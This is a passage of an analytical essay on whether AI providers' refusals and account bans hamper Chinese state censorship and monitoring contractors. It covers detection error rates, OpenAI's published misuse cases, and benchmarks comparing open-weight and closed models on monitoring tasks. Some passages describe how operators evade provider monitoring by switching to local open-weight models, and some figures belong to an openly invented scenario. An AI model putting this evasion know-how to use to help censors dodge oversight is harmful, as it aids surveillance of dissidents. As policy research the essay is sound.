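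A second check would help. If it also caught 90% of censors and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest users flagged by the first, about 810 censors and 1,000 honest users would be flagged by both. This assumes the two checks make different mistakes. Both would probably wrongly flag the analysts who follow hotel complaints, since those analysts do the same kind of work as the contractor.

How many mistakes are acceptable depends on what happens to the people the detector flags. If the model only leaves usernames out of their summaries, most of them lose little. If the provider closes their accounts, 100,000 wrongful bans would be far more harm than most providers would accept to stop 900 censors, particularly when nobody knows how many deletions those 900 contribute to.

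### The five requests

The same reasoning applies to the requests that the analyst in the invented town sent on the morning after the leak.

| Request | What it reveals alone | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize 412 posts | The subject, the place and the language | The same request for dozens of counties |
| Group and count them | An interest in what people are discussing | Groups that reappear with political risk grades |
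| Explain "almond weather" | The sender doesn't know the joke | The phrase in a later list of terms to block |
| Translate twelve Korean posts | The sender reads Chinese and probably not Korean | The translations in a report for an internet office |
| Polish the report | Whatever the report contains, perhaps the client and the risk grade | Often nothing more is needed |

Of the five requests, only the one to polish the report is likely to be recognizable as censorship work on its own. If the report has "For the county propaganda department" at the top, that line reveals more about the client than the other four requests combined. In OpenAI's cases, too, the operators revealed the most when they asked for help with pitches and reports. But the analyst can delete the line before pasting in the text. The rest is a note about a chemical smell with a grade of "moderate", which a health office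 might also write, though the count of posts proposing a gathering might make a reader question the note's purpose.

The summary, the grouping and the translation become suspicious only alongside other requests. Even then, what the provider sees is monitoring.

The request to explain the nickname will probably never stand out, because many people have a reason to ask and the answer is short. It would matter only if the same user later built a keyword list with the same model, but the person who builds the list is likely to be a platform employee using another account or no AI.

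The official's decision is invisible in all five.

### Data that would settle the question

A provider could run a blind test to measure how much a single request reveals. It would match accounts already linked to monitoring contractors or internet offices with accounts of honest users who do similar work, such as reporters, censorship researchers, health offices and companies that monitor hotel reviews. One group of reviewers would see a single request, chosen at random, and estimate who sent it. Another group would do the same after seeing the whole account. The difference between their scores would show how much the context helps. If the provider also published how often each cue appeared in each group of accounts, and which cues appeared together, outsiders could replace the invented ratios with measured ones.

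It would also help if providers reported, for every banned account, which signal first drew attention, how many requests the model had answered by then, and whether any earlier request had already revealed the purpose. OpenAI's case of the status reports suggests that some earlier requests had. Providers could publish these figures as totals to avoid helping contractors.

The test would still leave out the censors whom nobody has found. A provider could investigate a random sample of users who ask for summaries of posts, but if only 1 in 10,000 works for a censor, a sample of 10,000 accounts would contain one on average. The provider would have to sample more heavily from users who summarize posts about Chinese towns and correct for the uneven sampling. Investigators might also fail to recognize a careful contractor even after reading the whole account.

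Leaked files from a monitoring company would be better evidence. Suppose they listed 40 ChatGPT accounts that the company's staff had used, and OpenAI had banned 10 of them before the leak. That would suggest that OpenAI catches about a quarter of such accounts, at least at companies like that one. The files might also show which summaries an official had read before ordering a deletion.

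## Whether refusals and bans change what censors can do

If OpenAI had caught all 40 of those accounts, the monitoring company's staff would have lost ChatGPT, but they could have downloaded an open-weight model the same day, and OpenAI could not have seen or stopped what they did with it. Skeptics of provider policies think refusals and bans usually just move the work to another machine in this way, and the county official still gets the note about the almond weather by breakfast. If they are right, whether a provider judges requests, patterns or customers makes little difference to the people whose posts disappear.

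### The models censors say they run

The operators in the "Peer Review" case apparently designed their monitoring tool to run without ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) reports that the code they wanted debugged referred most often to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and ran it through Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own computer. The company saw no evidence that the tool ran on OpenAI's models and couldn't see whether anyone had deployed the code, so the case is evidence only of what the operators planned to use.

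The user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement in February 2026 described wider use of local models. According to OpenAI, the user's reports mentioned using AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing posts and internal paperwork, mostly with open-weight models run on the teams' own machines. One monthly report claimed that teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, which recognizes objects in images, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

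Officials had a reason to mention DeepSeek whether or not it helped them. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek* describes a rush to adopt the model in early 2025, when a county party secretary in Guangxi ordered officials to download it and the Chengdu police connected it to their data centers. It suggests that some of this was attention-seeking and perhaps "more symbolic than substantive". Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* adds that police were exploring the model for surveillance, data analysis and help with writing reports.

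Monitoring companies make firmer claims, though to customers. Ohlberg mentions some suppliers that put DeepSeek's R1 straight into their products and others that build their own models on it. USAGM's *Chinese cybersecurity firms rush to integrate DeepSeek, boosting Beijing’s censorship efforts* reports that Yidun, NetEase's security unit, said DeepSeek could recognize homophones, metaphors and characters that users had split into parts to get past filters. Many of the firms adopting DeepSeek monitor the internet for central and local governments.

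### The campaign that went ahead

Only one published case gives much detail about what happened after a refusal. In October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help the law enforcement user plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi. About two weeks later, the user's status report described the campaign as under way. The report followed five of the six parts of the original plan and left out the one about Inner Mongolia.

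The report listed hashtags that the operation had supposedly launched, including a Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI searched for the phrase and found it in small quantities on X, the art site Pixiv and Blogspot from late October, alongside memes about Takaichi's alleged far-right ties and American tariffs. One Pixiv account labeled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated. OpenAI's models had apparently not made them, so whoever made them probably used another company's model.

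Hardly anyone noticed the campaign. By 28 November, no video on the YouTube channel that OpenAI found had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. The user wrote in a report that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days.

OpenAI infers, with good reason, that the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT. The posts closely match the report, but that doesn't prove who published them, and OpenAI could not check the claim that operators had asked Japanese influencers for support. Outsiders also don't know whether another AI system helped with the planning. The user may not have needed one, because they had already drafted a six-part plan before asking ChatGPT to improve it.

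The refusal may still have hurt the campaign, which apparently launched with an awkward slogan that a good translator would have caught. In November, accounts began using a reworded hashtag with the same meaning in more natural Japanese, which OpenAI took to be the same operators' correction. The awkward wording hardly mattered, though, because so few people saw the campaign.

This was a propaganda campaign, so it needed an audience and accounts that foreign platforms would leave alone. The morning summary of the almond weather should be easier to move to a local model, because it needs only one reader, who is already waiting for it.

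### How far behind the open models are

Comparisons of AI models often use hard mathematics or programming, but a contractor doesn't need either to summarize complaints about a smell. Several recent studies tested tasks closer to the contractor's.

*Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (Hilbig, 2026) compares nine models on 34 political science tasks, such as deciding what event a text describes or which side it takes. Hilbig ran five open-weight models on a single laptop and used the other four through commercial services. The models were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses items or flags the wrong ones. On average, the best commercial model for each task scored only 0.015 higher than the best laptop model, though the lead was larger on tasks with long instructions or many categories. One of the commercial models, DeepSeek's V4 Pro,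 is also open-weight, so the gap between open and closed models may be even smaller. The fastest laptop model sorted 500 items in about five minutes, so it would need about four minutes for the 412 posts.

*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result for flagging individual posts. It tested models on rude, intolerant and threatening posts from the social network Bluesky. Open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card caught 81–97% of the offending posts, depending on the model and the offense, and closed models caught 72–98%. One of the open-weight models was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, so a contractor banned from ChatGPT could continue the same work with another OpenAI model.

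*LLM-XTM* (2026) offers a narrower comparison, on topic detection. It uses a language model to improve software that finds topics shared by texts in different languages. On Amazon reviews, the open Llama-3.3-70B produced topics of the same quality as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

*OPOR-Bench* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), from a team based mainly at Chinese institutions, is the test most like the contractor's job. It gave five models news articles and an average of about 400 tweets on each of 463 crises. For each crisis, the models had to write a public opinion report with a summary, a timeline, an account of what people were arguing about and advice on how to respond. DeepSeek-R1, which monitoring suppliers say they use, scored just below Gemini 2.5 Pro and slightly above GPT-4o. A difference of 0.04 points on a five-point scale is unlikely to matter to an official who reads the report quickly.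 The models did best on events with clear facts, such as industrial accidents, and all were very poor at dating the stages of public attention. GPT-4o assigned the scores, and it agreed with human experts much more closely about facts than about the quality of the advice.

Models have more trouble with larger batches of posts. Shi, Ousidhoum and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Text Analytics Evaluation Framework*, asked models 470 questions about batches of 10 to 1,000 English tweets, such as how many expressed a given emotion. Above about 500 tweets, open-weight models became much worse at every kind of question, while closed models struggled mainly with numbers. A contractor could avoid much of this problem by having the model label posts one at a time, as Hilbig did, and counting the labels with ordinary software.

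Closed models may have a more useful lead in coded Chinese. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, collected 900 Chinese restaurant and business reviews with hidden meanings. The title works because the Mandarin for "not tasty" sounds like "newspaper eat" when said quickly. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the best of five models at recognizing coded reviews, with an F1 of 0.78, narrowly ahead of two of the cheaper closed models. Llama 3.1 8B, the model named in the "Peer Review" code, came last with 0.46.

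In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) got a different result with newer models and 800 reviews from the same collection. About half the reviews were coded, so guessing would be right about half the time. With the best instructions the researchers tried, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right far more often than DeepSeek V4 Flash, a lighter open-weight model, and GPT-5.4 fell between them at 70%. When the models had to pick out the coded words, Sonnet found 62% of them and DeepSeek 24%. On English posts, the three models scored nearly the same.

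| Task | Best open-weight | Best closed or commercial | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sorting of political texts (F1) | 0.735 | 0.740 | Hilbig |
| Complex sorting of political texts (F1) | 0.555 | 0.605 | Hilbig |
| Public opinion report (out of 5) | 3.67 | 3.71 | Yu and colleagues |
| Recognizing coded English posts | 83% | 84% | Firoozfar and colleagues |
| Recognizing coded Chinese reviews | 63% | 81% | Firoozfar and colleagues |

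None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, open or closed. Results on hidden insults in restaurant reviews may also not apply to political code words. "Almond weather" should be easier to decode than "newspaper eat" because the surrounding posts mention a smell and headaches. So the skeptics are probably right that a contractor who wants a plain summary in Chinese would lose little by switching models.

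### Why officials used a foreign service anyway

People who apparently worked for the Chinese state kept using ChatGPT even though OpenAI does not offer it in China, they had free alternatives, and they were showing sensitive reports to an American company. The law enforcement user came back after ChatGPT refused a request, and OpenAI was still announcing bans of likely Chinese accounts in June 2026.

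This suggests ChatGPT gave these users something they valued, though perhaps only convenience. An official who already has a ChatGPT account on a phone doesn't have to ask the technical department for access to a local model. None of the published requests shows a user comparing ChatGPT's work with DeepSeek's.

People can also use closed models to build tools that later run without those models. In the "Peer Review" case, an operator used ChatGPT to fix code for a tool that would run on Llama. Banning the operator before the code worked might have delayed the tool, but a ban after that would have had no effect on it.

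Refusals and bans seem more likely to affect monitoring in foreign languages. Ohlberg reports that the monitoring industry is short of skilled people who know foreign languages, while even small Chinese cities with few international ties want their contractors to cover Western platforms. Generative AI eases that shortage, and open-weight models can do some of the work. But Ryan and colleagues found that commercial Chinese models handle Korean and several other minority languages poorly. If the contractor in the invented town lost access to a foreign model, the summary might still arrive on time but leave out the twelve Korean posts.

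Such a gap might matter for only a few hours, but a county office can do little once a story has spread. If the Korean posts were the first to propose a gathering, a contractor who missed them on Tuesday night might not warn the official until the whole town knew about the plan.

### What investigators learned from one account

A provider that investigates an account can also publish what it finds. The law enforcement user's requests referred to more than 100 tactics for identifying, pressuring and silencing critics. According to one request, operators had created fake Bluesky accounts in the names of leading dissidents, in case the dissidents themselves joined. OpenAI checked and found five accounts that appeared to impersonate Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024.

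Another request described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of the dissident Jie Lijian. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported similar posts in 2023 without access to these files. Platforms can use such details to look for more impostors, and the targets learn who is probably harassing them. The details are especially valuable because, as Ohlberg notes, Chinese military and intelligence units rarely disclose what they buy.

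However, the evidence comes from the investigation, and the ban prevents OpenAI from gathering more from the account. If ChatGPT had refused every suspicious request from the start, the user might have left before revealing much. If OpenAI had let the account run for another year to learn more, ChatGPT would have been polishing reports on the harassment of dissidents in the meantime. Publishing the case also warns other officials to use local models for their paperwork, where no provider can read it. In the "Peer Review" case, OpenAI acknowledged that judging the tool's impact would require information from people who operate open-source models.

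### Refusing even if it changes nothing

A provider may have a reason to refuse even when the contractor can get the same summary elsewhere. Ohlberg argues that Western countries have both strategic and normative reasons to withhold money, expertise and technology from China's work on manipulating social media. Unlike the strategic reason, the normative one can apply even if withholding help makes no difference.

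The argument from complicity is that people are responsible for what they take part in, as well as for how things turn out. A locksmith who knowingly opens a dissident's door for the secret police has helped with the arrest, even if another locksmith was ready to do it. Similarly, a provider that knows its summary will help an official choose posts to delete has helped to delete them. The excuse that somebody else would have done it also works badly as a general rule. If every provider relied on it, the censor would always have willing suppliers, and the excuse would be true only because all of them had used it.

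The main objection is that a refusal with no effect protects only the provider's conscience, since the nurse's video disappears either way. Mistaken refusals also deny reporters, exiles and doctors help they need. Someone who cared mainly about the town's residents might prefer a provider that helps both the reporter and the contractor to one that helps neither.

That objection is persuasive against refusing requests on suspicion, but it is much weaker once the provider knows who the customer is, because closing one contractor's account does not harm honest users. The complicity argument is therefore a good reason for OpenAI to ban someone who submits reports on harassing dissidents, though it does little to justify refusing to explain local jokes to strangers.

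Meta made the model named in the "Peer Review" code, but because the model was open-weight, Meta had no account to close and no requests to read. If complicity requires knowledge of the particular customer, a developer can avoid it by releasing open weights, because it then can't find out who uses the model. Anyone who thinks this lets developers off too easily has to say what a developer should foresee before release, which is a harder question than whether to close an account.

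### Records that would settle it

The best evidence would be a contractor's internal logs from the months before and after a ban. They would show when each report was sent, which model wrote it, how long employees spent correcting it, and which nicknames and foreign-language posts it missed. If the reports kept arriving at seven with the same content, the skeptics would be right about that contractor. If Korean posts disappeared from the reports for a month, the ban would have reduced what the contractor could do.

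Researchers would also need logs from a similar contractor that had never used a foreign model, because a new DeepSeek release in the same month might improve everyone's reports and hide the effect of the ban.

A leaked dataset like the Baidu one that Global Voices described could show a contractor switching models if it also recorded which model gave each answer and the date.

Procurement records are easier to get but would be less conclusive. If a county's procurement notice required the model to run on the county's own servers, a foreign provider's ban could not directly interrupt daily work under that contract. If buyers began to accept lower accuracy or fewer languages after a wave of bans, that would suggest the bans had hurt them. But notices only describe what buyers want, and the most secretive agencies publish few of them.

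Logs would still not record deletions, but providers could help researchers study them. A provider knows which counties a banned account covered and when it closed the account. It could share those places and dates, without the conversations, with researchers who measure how long posts survive, as Zhu and colleagues did on Weibo in 2012. If posts about new local stories then stayed up longer in those counties than in similar ones nearby, and this happened after several bans, it would be the first direct evidence that closing an account had kept posts online.
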